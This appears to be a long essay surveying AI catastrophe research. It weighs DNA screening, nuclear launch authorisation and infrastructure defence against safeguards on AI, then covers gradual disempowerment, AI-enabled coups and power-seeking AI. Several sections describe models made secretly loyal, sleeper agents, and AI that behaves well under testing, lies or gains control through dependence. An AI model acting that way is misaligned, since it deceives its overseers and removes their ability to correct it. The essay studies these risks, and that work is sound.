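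Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the checkpoint before superintelligence, although they see two obstacles. Developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it, which is hard when new abilities appear unexpectedly and tools for looking inside a model can mislead. Everyone able to build such a system would also have to hold back. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading laboratory joined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

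If a treaty on superintelligence is the most promising checkpoint, the chokepoint premise is doubtful, because such a treaty would restrict the AI without adding any safeguards to the weapons.

### Defences downstream of the model

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a stronger case for guarding weapons. They argue that developers cannot build a model that nobody can misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The better defences against fraud are downstream of the model, in spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where people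 buy materials and where suppliers screen orders.

They think stronger infrastructure and better cybersecurity would also help against AI systems that act contrary to their developers' wishes. They consider catastrophes of that kind the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

Narayanan and Kapoor also come closer to the counting premise than Richards, Vermeer or Smith. They write that terrorists' use of language models does not make bioterrorism an AI risk, any more than their use of the internet makes it an internet risk. Their reason is that existing defences, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against terrorists who use AI. They therefore use the chokepoint premise to support something like the counting premise.

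The danger can grow even if a defence works as well as ever. Suppose that screening stops nine attempted attacks in ten. If there are 10 attempts in a decade, one succeeds. If AI raises the number of attempts to 50, five succeed. A measure that stopped AI from adding those 40 attempts would prevent four of the five successful attacks.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against trying to control AI through a chokepoint. Nuclear controls could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make or replace. Kapoor and Narayanan see no similar physical chokepoint for AI, and they expect rivals to match the leading models within months. They therefore think a policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands would depend on a single chokepoint that is likely to fail. They prefer resilience,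 meaning many defences across society that limit harm wherever it starts.

This is a good argument against relying on AI controls alone, but it applies equally to relying on DNA screening alone. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend several biological defences, including tracking who has access to dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. They concede that governments have done little of this, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The comparison is therefore partly between imperfect AI safeguards and downstream defences that mostly don't exist yet.

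In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends fewer warheads, limits on planet-heating chemicals and better pandemic surveillance. These steps would make humanity safer whether the threat came from AI or from something else. Only the limits on chemicals would restrict access to a means of killing. Fewer warheads would reduce the damage after a launch, and surveillance would help people respond to an outbreak already under way. Progress on reducing warheads has been poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development because people value its benefits, but supports safety research, partly because it also reduces smaller, more certain harms.

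### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can screen orders by checking who the customer is and whether the order matches a known danger. American guidance on screening was voluntary when it began in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 a new president's executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff sent a letter asking whether they had done so (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

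The replacement rules came on 5 November 2026. Wang (2026) describes them in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article based on a report in *Science*. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The government will phase the rules in over 340 days.

Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that the agency responsible for it will get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, but regrets that it covers only researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it applies only in the United States and leaves out benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can modify pathogens without ordering DNA. She would also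 spend more on vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help in any pandemic.

Congress could extend the duty to private buyers. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would require gene synthesis companies to screen all customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to act on the existing text. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep selling to American buyers.

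Even supporters of screening do not expect complete coverage soon. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through, a precaution that would be unnecessary if every supplier screened well. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that updated screening software handled AI-altered sequences well, but called for new methods before AI improves further.

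### Human authorisation of nuclear use

The chokepoint for nuclear weapons is the decision to launch them, which someone with the authority has to make and other people have to carry out. Richards and colleagues think nearly everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of this chain of command. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But their statement provided for no inspections, and neither country can easily check what software the other uses in its command systems.

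Human authorisation is a strong barrier against an AI system or a hacker that tries to launch missiles directly. It is weaker against false information. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. The safeguard worked because Petrov distrusted the system. An officer whose AI system had been right a thousand times might believe a false alarm, especially with only minutes to decide. Human authorisation also would not stop leaders who chose nuclear war during a dispute over AI.

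### Power, water and communications

Infrastructure can't be guarded at a single point, because a large country has thousands of substations, waterworks and telephone exchanges owned by different companies and local governments. Operators protect them by fixing software flaws, keeping control systems off the internet and preparing to run the equipment by hand. Manual operation can limit the damage when other defences fail. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by operating the equipment manually.

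Kapoor and Narayanan say power grids and hospitals are among the systems that are poorly defended today. They consider AI companies' programs to help defenders, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, important but insufficient. They would extend AI-assisted security testing to power grids, hospitals and similar systems, and reward experts for finding flaws beyond those in technology companies' products. Operators would still have to fix the flaws.

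Operators may also introduce the danger themselves. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that as advanced AI becomes part of essential services, its failures could disrupt them. Defences against outside attack are of little use against a system that the operator has put in charge of the grid.

The three chokepoints would stop different initiators.

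| Chokepoint | People using AI | An AI system acting on its own | A malfunction | A state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Those who depend on a supplier that screens | Only if it or its helpers depend on such a supplier | Rarely | No, if it makes its own DNA |
| Human authorisation of nuclear use | Hackers trying to cause a launch | Yes, unless it deceives the people in charge | Yes, if people recognise the error in time | No, if its leaders want war |
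| Protection of infrastructure | Many hackers | Depends on its skill and what it already controls | Often, if backups work | Some cyberattacks, but not bombing |

All three chokepoints can work without anyone identifying the initiator. A supplier can refuse a suspicious order without knowing whether a person or an AI system placed it. This is the best point in favour of the chokepoint premise, because AI's role can be hard to establish even after an event. But the table also shows that each chokepoint leaves some initiators unaffected, and an initiator blocked at a guarded weapon may look for another.

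### Whether attackers switch

Blocking one means of killing can save lives even when others remain. Until the 1960s, the gas in British homes contained enough carbon monoxide to be lethal. Suppliers then gradually replaced it with non-toxic gas. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for more than 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Some people may have turned to another method, but most of those who would have died by gas did not kill themselves another way.

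A suicidal crisis often passes, so an obstacle that delays someone can be enough to prevent a suicide. Terrorists plan for longer and have more reason to adapt. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. An AI system that pursued a goal steadily for years would probably adapt as terrorists do, and might be better at finding alternatives.

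In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox recommend modelling attackers' decisions instead of treating them as fixed odds. Analysts often give each kind of attack a probability, multiply it by the chance of success and the likely damage, and recommend defending against whatever scores highest. This works for earthquakes, because building codes don't change how likely an earthquake is. But attackers who plan ahead can see the defences and choose another kind of attack, so a defence plan can change the probabilities it was based on. Their choice also depends on what they know, which may be quite different from what the analyst knows.

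### An example with three routes

Suppose an attacker has three routes to a catastrophe, which succeed 50%, 40% and 20% of the time, and a government can completely close the first. How much closing it helps depends on how the attacker chooses a route.

| How the attacker behaves | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can use only the first route | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Picks a route at random and never switches | 36.7% | 20% | 45% |
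| Tries every open route in turn | 76% | 52% | 32% |
| Always takes the best open route | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Picks at random among the open routes | 36.7% | 30% | 18% |

An attacker who picks a route at random has an average chance of success of (50 + 40 + 20)/3, or 36.7%. If attackers never switch, the third of them who would have used the closed route fail, and the average falls to (0 + 40 + 20)/3, or 20%. If they instead choose at random between the two open routes, the average falls only to 30%. A planner who assumed that attackers would not switch would expect their chance of success to fall by 45%, but if they did switch it would fall by only 18%. The figures for an attacker who tries every route assume that success on each is independent of the others, so the chance of failing on all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%.

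Spending more to guard the same route may achieve nothing. If an attacker always takes the best open route, and the first succeeds 50% of the time and the second 40%, cutting the first route's success rate to 40% is as good as closing it, because the attacker can still use the second. Closing the first route helps even less if planners have missed another. If an unlisted route succeeds 45% of the time, closing the first lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 50% to 45%.

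If the same money could instead pay for an AI safeguard that prevented 30% of attempts before the attacker chose a route, the risk would fall by 30% in every row. Closing the first route would reduce the risk by less than that if the attacker always takes the best route available, and by much more if the attacker has only one route. So the chokepoint premise can be true of one attacker and false of another, even when both use the same pathogen and the safeguards cost the same.

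AI safeguards face substitution too. A terrorist refused by one chatbot can try another, or download a model that anyone can modify. If half of those 30% found another model, the safeguard would prevent only 15% of attempts, and closing the first route would be the better choice in every row.

### How many routes a very capable AI would have

Two forum members disagreed about how far AI risk overlaps with biological risk because they differed over how many routes to catastrophe an AI system would have. The pseudonymous blogger titotal saw pathogens as the only promising route for now, and David Manheim disagreed. Manheim works on biological risk and founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*.

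titotal had looked closely at molecular nanotechnology and concluded that it was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. An AI enemy would be foolish to work on it when biological weapons already exist. Nuclear war seemed difficult to arrange as well. Few countries have enough warheads, people have to launch them, and fooling one person would not be enough unless that person was the president. titotal thought the likeliest nuclear route was a false alarm like the one in 1983. This view also rested on doubts that AI would rapidly improve itself into something far beyond human ability.

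Manheim disagreed about both the near and the distant future. In the near term, Manheim argued, a pathogen much worse than natural diseases is harder to make than people suppose, and one that kills everyone while humanity fights back may not be possible. Manheim thought closing one route would hardly matter against later systems with vast resources, and added that even a complete solution to biological risk would probably not remove the danger. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* similarly contrasts pathogens, which have to attack human bodies, with AI, which could also attack computers, infrastructure and whole economies. A third participant guessed that blocking routes one at a time might delay a hostile superintelligence by years, or only by weeks.

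The chokepoint premise depends more on the gap between the best route and the next best than on the number of routes. If an AI system's three routes succeeded 50%, 5% and 2% of the time, closing the first would cut the risk by 90%, even if the system always switched to the second. If they succeeded 50%, 49% and 48% of the time, closing the first would cut the risk by only 2%. titotal's picture is close to the first case, and Manheim's long-term picture is close to the second. Both could be right about different periods, because a more capable system would probably improve most on the routes that are now too difficult.

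For this reason, guarding the weapons may be more useful now than later. A delay could also help a great deal, but only if people used the time to discover what the system was doing and were still able to shut it down.

### What each kind of safeguard can do

Weapon safeguards work against attackers who don't use AI. They also work when AI safeguards have failed or never existed, for example because someone stole a model, removed its protections or trained one in a country without AI rules. They work especially well against attackers with limited skill. Manheim told Transformer that few people want to commit terrorism, and according to the article, those who do rarely have the biological expertise. AI could supply some of that expertise, but a novice with a good chatbot may still have only one route to a weapon and has to get the materials from someone.

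AI safeguards can prevent an attempt by any route, including ones nobody has thought of. If training gave a system goals that did not conflict with human ones, it would have no reason to try to evade DNA screening. These safeguards would also cover ways people could lose power to AI without any weapon, which guarding laboratories and launch sites could not affect.

In the earlier example of six paths to catastrophe, with a total risk of 6%, perfect guards on pathogens and nuclear weapons would remove 4 percentage points and leave the 2 points from an AI takeover without weapons. Perfect AI safeguards would remove 4.5 points and leave the 1.5 points from pandemics and nuclear wars that don't involve AI. Both reductions include the 2.5 points from AI catastrophes that use pathogens or nuclear weapons. But if an AI system that could no longer get a pathogen took over without weapons instead,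 the guards on the weapons would remove only 3 points.

Real safeguards are far from perfect, so it often makes sense to guard both the AI and the weapons. If each safeguard independently stopped half of the attempts it faced, a quarter would get through. The safeguards can also strengthen each other. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a watermark Google DeepMind developed for proteins designed with AI, which could help DNA suppliers judge whether an order is safe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, protected models and compulsory screening together cut the forecast risk of a human-caused epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. That forecast supports combining the two, but it does not show whether screening contributed more, as the chokepoint premise requires.

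People can also favour guarding the weapons for reasons that have little to do with how AI would kill. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra put the existential risk from AI at 20–30% and the risk from biology at 1–3%, yet advised many generalists in AI safety and policy to move to biosecurity, because it had been neglected and had plenty of straightforward work, which was harder to find in AI. Her advice was about where the next few people would do the most good, and it could stop being right once enough of them had moved.

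## How humans could lose power permanently without mass killing

The route premise covers only killing, but an AI system or a small group of people could end up in charge of the world with nearly everyone still alive. Researchers have described paths ranging from an unplanned drift over decades to a coup that takes a few days.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes several ways humans could lose power. AI systems could dominate people, by illegitimately making them do things they would not otherwise do; incapacitate them, by leaving them unable to build decent lives; or disenfranchise them, by taking away their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement is the closest of these to disempowerment in the usual sense. Bales imagines AI systems that leave most of the Earth's resources to humans and use the rest of the galaxy for their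 own civilisation. Humans would be free and comfortable but would have no say in most of what happened.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the slowest path, on which no AI system has to seek power or disobey anyone. The paper gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and obey the law, so they cannot neglect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

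In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Businesses serve people who can pay, and most people can pay because they earn wages. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, that income would go to the owners of AI systems, or to the systems themselves if the law let them own property. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Workers would also stop learning skills that machines were about to take over, which would speed up their replacement. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while before collapsing, so early wage figures could look reassuring.

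Ideas, too, have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated ideas mostly to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data for later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

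Governments have had good reason to educate people and give them rights, because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Rentier states, which live mainly off income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages could end up in the same position. With AI, it would also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

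Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another creates a new weakness each time. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people who used to fund the state would depend on it. If it regulated AI-made propaganda, it would gain more control over what citizens hear. If voters demanded and got more direct power over the government, anyone whose AI systems shaped voters' beliefs could capture it more easily. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

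In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to many Indigenous peoples in North America, who remain marginal in the states around them even though their art and traditions are in some ways thriving. In the worse outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs, much as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about farmland.

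### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a slow path, but one that ends in a collapse from which society cannot recover. In this "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something sets off the collapse. A "decisive" risk would instead come as one sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligence seizing control.

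The accumulative path starts with a local problem, such as a faulty trading program or a wave of faked videos. The problem spreads to connected systems. Some effects then reinforce themselves, as when surveillance provokes resistance, which brings more surveillance. Each round leaves society less able to repair the damage, until it reaches a threshold beyond which it cannot withstand even a modest shock. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that holds under increasing pressure and then shatters.

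In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars. The trigger is an attack on infrastructure, which is on the route premise's list, so the counting premise would count the whole catastrophe as an infrastructure risk. But the attack does lasting damage only because earlier events had made society fragile, and better-protected power stations would leave it just as fragile when the next shock came.

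The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the collapse would be irreversible. Civilisations have collapsed before, and people recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would last, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. A better reply might be that a global collapse would leave no unaffected countries to help the others rebuild.

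### Resistance and the evidence so far

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, when in practice people who lose their work or status organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results across countries, because the European Union has strong protections for workers and the Communist Party keeps a tight hold on China's economy. A single worldwide slide into powerlessness would be only one of many possible futures.

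This is a good reason to doubt that the drift is inevitable, but the examples also partly support Kulveit and colleagues. The machine breakers lost after the government sent soldiers against them. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI, and they could bargain because the studios still needed them. A strike by people nobody needs would be much less effective. On differences between countries, Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI might lose influence to others that did not.

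The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman spend much of their oil money on public jobs and services. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, is wrong to group them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. They are better evidence for the milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive large revenues that do not come from citizens' work. That history fits the paper's advice to tax AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens.

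Nobody has tested the whole chain of events from better AI to powerless humans. Chin draws one version as a flowchart, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford to survive. The flowchart helps show where governments could intervene, for example by making sure people's needs are met, but it is not evidence that one step will lead to the next.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a smaller kind of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, such as a user being left with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. Deferring to the chatbot does not count by itself, which is sensible, since a patient who takes a doctor's advice has not lost power in any worrying sense. But conversations are little evidence of whether governments will stop needing taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including AI's share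 of the economy, its share of major corporate decisions, and how complex laws have become.

Researchers also disagree about where the drift would begin. Kulveit and colleagues treat the economy, culture and the state as affecting one another. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, because culture gives people the values they use to govern everything else. It argues that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites dates from 2014, and the size of such effects is still in dispute. Job losses would be easier to measure than cultural change and would probably give a clearer early warning.

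### A small group that seizes a state

Power could also change hands much faster. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, allowing one person or a small group to take over even an established democracy.

A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey no one else. The boss of an AI company could instead make the company's models secretly loyal to the boss. Each generation of models would train the next to serve the boss while appearing to serve everyone, until the army bought robots that ran on these models. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Leaders could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan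 strategy or break into other people's machines.

The takeover could be military or political. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so controlling a fraction of a country's robots might be enough. In a political takeover, an elected leader would use loyal AI systems to watch opponents, spread propaganda and find gaps in the constitution. Each step might look legal, and no violence would be needed.

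All of this requires AI that outperforms top human experts at the relevant tasks, and some of it also requires armies and governments to give such systems a lot of authority. Davidson and colleagues say the danger is much greater if one AI project is far ahead of the others, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. The plotters could also succeed and then lose power to their own AI systems, if those systems had only pretended to be loyal.

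A successful coup would leave at least one human in control. Bales would not call humanity disenfranchised in that case, because a dictator's whims are still a form of human influence. For everyone else, though, living under the dictator would differ little from living in a world where no human had control.

### Money, persuasion and dependence

AI systems with goals of their own might gain control without a coup if they are too useful to refuse. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) compares them to chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans, keep in a laboratory and reward with food for solving problems. The chimpanzees don't care about people, but they can design vaccines and help their users win elections and make billions of dollars. When a pandemic breaks out, the pressure to use them is enormous. Politicians and companies that refuse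 their help lose to those that accept it. As people rely on the chimpanzees for more and more, the chimpanzees get opportunities to seek power.

An AI system in this position could earn money, hire people, buy computing power and persuade officials to trust it. It would have a reason to behave well during testing, because that would get it released. People might still catch early systems lying or trying to escape, and Carlsmith thinks such warnings would help. But a developer who penalised a model for lying might only teach it to avoid lies that people could detect. More capable systems would also be better at judging which misbehaviour people would catch, so the warnings might become rarer as the danger grew.

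*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists power-seeking by AI and permanent human disempowerment as separate steps in Carlsmith's argument. Bales thinks the move from the first to the second has received too little attention. One party can gain power without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, and the patients can also do more with their lives. An AI system that grew rich by inventing things might similarly leave people better off.

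Bales argues that people would probably lose out badly only if some AI systems had goals so large that no amount of resources was enough. Systems that sought to control people, rather than just take what they needed, would also have to be strong enough to do so, but not so strong that they had little use for human labour and little to fear from human anger. Even then, trade might serve an AI system better than conquest, because people would fight back, perhaps with other AI systems as allies. Bales considers the arguments for extreme disempowerment speculative and the question unsettled. People will probably hand a lot of authority to AI because it is useful, but we can't infer from this whether they could take it back.

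### Whether lasting control needs force

A sceptic can object that these accounts leave out what happens when people try to take their power back. People can strike, stop paying, vote for someone who promises to switch the machines off, or cut the cables to a data centre. To stay in control for good, an AI system or its owners would have to stop them, which takes force or a believable threat of it. The catastrophe would then involve weapons after all, and guarding them would again look like the way to prevent it.

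Much of the research supports the sceptic. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and suppress it before it has any effect, and they also mention autonomous military units. The military route to a coup relies on force throughout. Bales finds the case for disempowerment most straightforward if force works better for AI systems than trade does.

However, force is unnecessary against people who do not object. AI companions can offer more patience and affection than most humans, and a system that shaped what people wanted would not need to threaten them. People may also not know what to object to. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a future in which elections continue, but representatives approve recommendations from systems that no human can follow. Opposition fails there without censorship or arrests,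 because nobody understands the decisions well enough to contest them. This argument holds only while life is tolerable, since voters can remove a government over a power cut without understanding the decisions that caused it.

Dependence could hold back even people who do object. If AI systems ran a country's hospitals, power stations and food deliveries, and hardly anyone remembered how to do the work by hand, switching the systems off would kill patients and empty the shops. A government might therefore leave them on even though nobody had threatened it.

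People may also want to stop delegating to AI but be unable to coordinate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals, so it can lose control through many separate, often rational decisions to delegate. In a hypothetical case, ten countries each decide whether to let AI systems run their economies and governments. Each country that does so gains 3 points in wealth and security, but reduces human influence over the world by half a point for all ten.

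| What the countries do | Result for a country that delegates | Result for a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None delegates | – | 0 |
| One delegates | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Nine delegate | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| All ten delegate | −2 | – |

Each country does better by delegating, whatever the others do, yet all ten end up worse off than if none had. A country that then withdrew alone would fall from −2 to −4.5, so no one has to force it to stay. But countries sometimes negotiate their way out of such traps, as in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A failure to coordinate can therefore last a long time without force, but it isn't necessarily permanent.

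The British aristocracy lost its powerful position with little violence. At the start of the nineteenth century, it owned much of the country's land and dominated Parliament. Industry then created new fortunes, mostly for other people. In 1911 the House of Lords gave up its veto over most laws after the government threatened to have the king create hundreds of new lords. Kulveit and colleagues cite this decline as evidence that owning capital does not guarantee power when an economy changes quickly. That weakens the case for expecting humans to keep their influence by living off shares in AI companies. The comparison is limited because the aristocrats lost out to other humans and could marry into the new fortunes or invest in them.

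The sceptic could reply that this still depends on force, because a protester who tried to unplug a data centre would be stopped by guards and then the police. But landlords can also call on bailiffs, and nobody counts high rents as a risk from weapons. Human guards and police can also change sides. If machines enforced the rules instead, they might never do so, and the sceptic's objection would be much stronger. People could probably lose power without force, but stopping them from ever taking it back, however often they changed their minds, would probably require force.

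### Police, drones and supplies as existing weapons

If permanent disempowerment does need force, the next question is whether that force comes from the weapons on the route premise's list.

| Means of keeping power | On the premise's list? | Where people could guard against it |
|---|---|---|
| Police and mass surveillance | No | Privacy law, and officers who can refuse orders |
| Armed drones and robots | No, though a defender could add them | Military purchasing and the chain of command |
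| Cutting off food, water or power | Partly | Ownership and operation of the supplies |
| Threatening to use a pathogen or nuclear weapon | Yes | Laboratories and launch procedures |

Control of supplies is the hardest case. An AI system that wrecked a city's waterworks would be attacking infrastructure, but one that already ran the waterworks could get the same result by closing the valves to a rebellious district. Cutting off a whole country's water for weeks would kill on a huge scale, and the route premise would cover it. But usually the threat would be enough, and nobody would die.

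A threat that works causes no deaths, even when it involves a weapon on the list. Suppose an AI system forced governments to surrender by threatening to release a virus. A risk table that counted only pandemics killing a tenth of humanity would leave this event out, although the threat relied on a pathogen. The counting premise wouldn't cover it either, because that premise is only about where to count mass killing.

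The chokepoint premise holds up better for coups. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no one person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. These measures guard a weapon, and they could work whether the plotter was a general or an AI system. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to audit models for secret loyalties, which is a safeguard on the AI itself. Neither kind of measure would do much about a slow loss of jobs and votes. Disarming humanity could also make disempowerment easier, because, as Bales notes, humans who could still retaliate with sufficiently destructive weapons might deter AI systems from taking the Earth's resources.

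### What would make the loss permanent

For Sienicki and Sienicki, permanent disempowerment requires that humans have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or replace whoever is in charge, so low influence at one moment may still be reversible.

The second condition is very demanding. Let *rₜ* be the chance that people regain control in year *t* if they have not done so already. The chance that they never regain it is

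(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × (1 − *r*₃) × …,

continued without end. If the chance of recovery stays at 1% a year, the loss has about a 37% chance of lasting a century but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. Any constant chance, however small, means that people almost certainly recover in the end, provided they survive. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every fifty years, there is a 48% chance that they never do. For a loss to be permanent, something has to keep making recovery less likely.

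Bad governments have ended in the past when dictators died and their heirs quarreled, or when soldiers and officials deserted. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove these weaknesses, because a ruler could replace human supporters with loyal AI systems and leave them to pursue the same goals long after the ruler's death. Foreign countries could still intervene if the ruler controlled only one country. They could no longer do so if that country's lead in AI let it dominate the others, or if countries signed treaties not to interfere with one another and used AI to make the treaties permanent.

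On the gradual path, recovery would become harder mainly because people would forget how to manage without AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that earlier societies ran on human labour, so they tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs, while a society that ran on machines could carry on without meeting them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humanity has been resilient partly because its many countries and institutions tend to fail in different ways and at different times. If most of them relied on the same few AI systems, they could all fail together. People might also lose the ability to form their own goals, and then they would not try to recover.

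Ordinary inertia falls far short of a permanent loss of power, as Jedlička's example of lock-in shows. A British law of 1846 set the track width for most new railway lines, and much of the world still uses that width. Changing it would be very expensive, but a country that badly wanted to could do it. Most of the dependence on AI observable today is of this kind. It would become more serious if it kept getting more expensive to reverse, or if somebody gained the power to stop anyone from trying.

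Recovery could also become more likely if AI systems broke down, competed with one another or helped people who asked them to. A country that lets AI systems run its tax office would give up very little power if it kept trained staff, a second supplier and the legal right to cancel the contract. A country without any of these could hold regular elections whose winners had no way to change how the country was run.

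## Whether disempowerment without deaths counts as an existential catastrophe

If AI systems permanently took power from humans but left nearly everyone alive, the event would not show up in a table of deaths. Many people who study existential risk would still call it an existential catastrophe, as they would extinction. They follow Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, which refer to humanity's potential and set no minimum number of deaths.

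### The argument from lost potential

Extinction kills everyone alive and prevents everything later generations could have done. For Bostrom and Ord, the loss of that future separates extinction from other disasters with enormous death tolls, and people could lose it without dying. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* lists "flawed realisation" alongside extinction as a kind of existential risk. In a flawed realisation, civilisation develops very advanced technology but ends up permanently and drastically worse than it could have been.

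Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

- An event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.
- If humans permanently lose control to AI systems, those systems will determine what the future is like.
- A future that AI systems determine would be worth far less than the best future humans could have reached.

It follows that a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

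*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* relies on a more cautious version of the claim, that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. The word "unintentional" excludes cases where people deliberately hand over power to successors they have good reason to trust. Kulveit and colleagues make the same claim about a slow drift into disempowerment that nobody chose. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the loss of influence has to be permanent and extensive enough to curtail what humanity can become.

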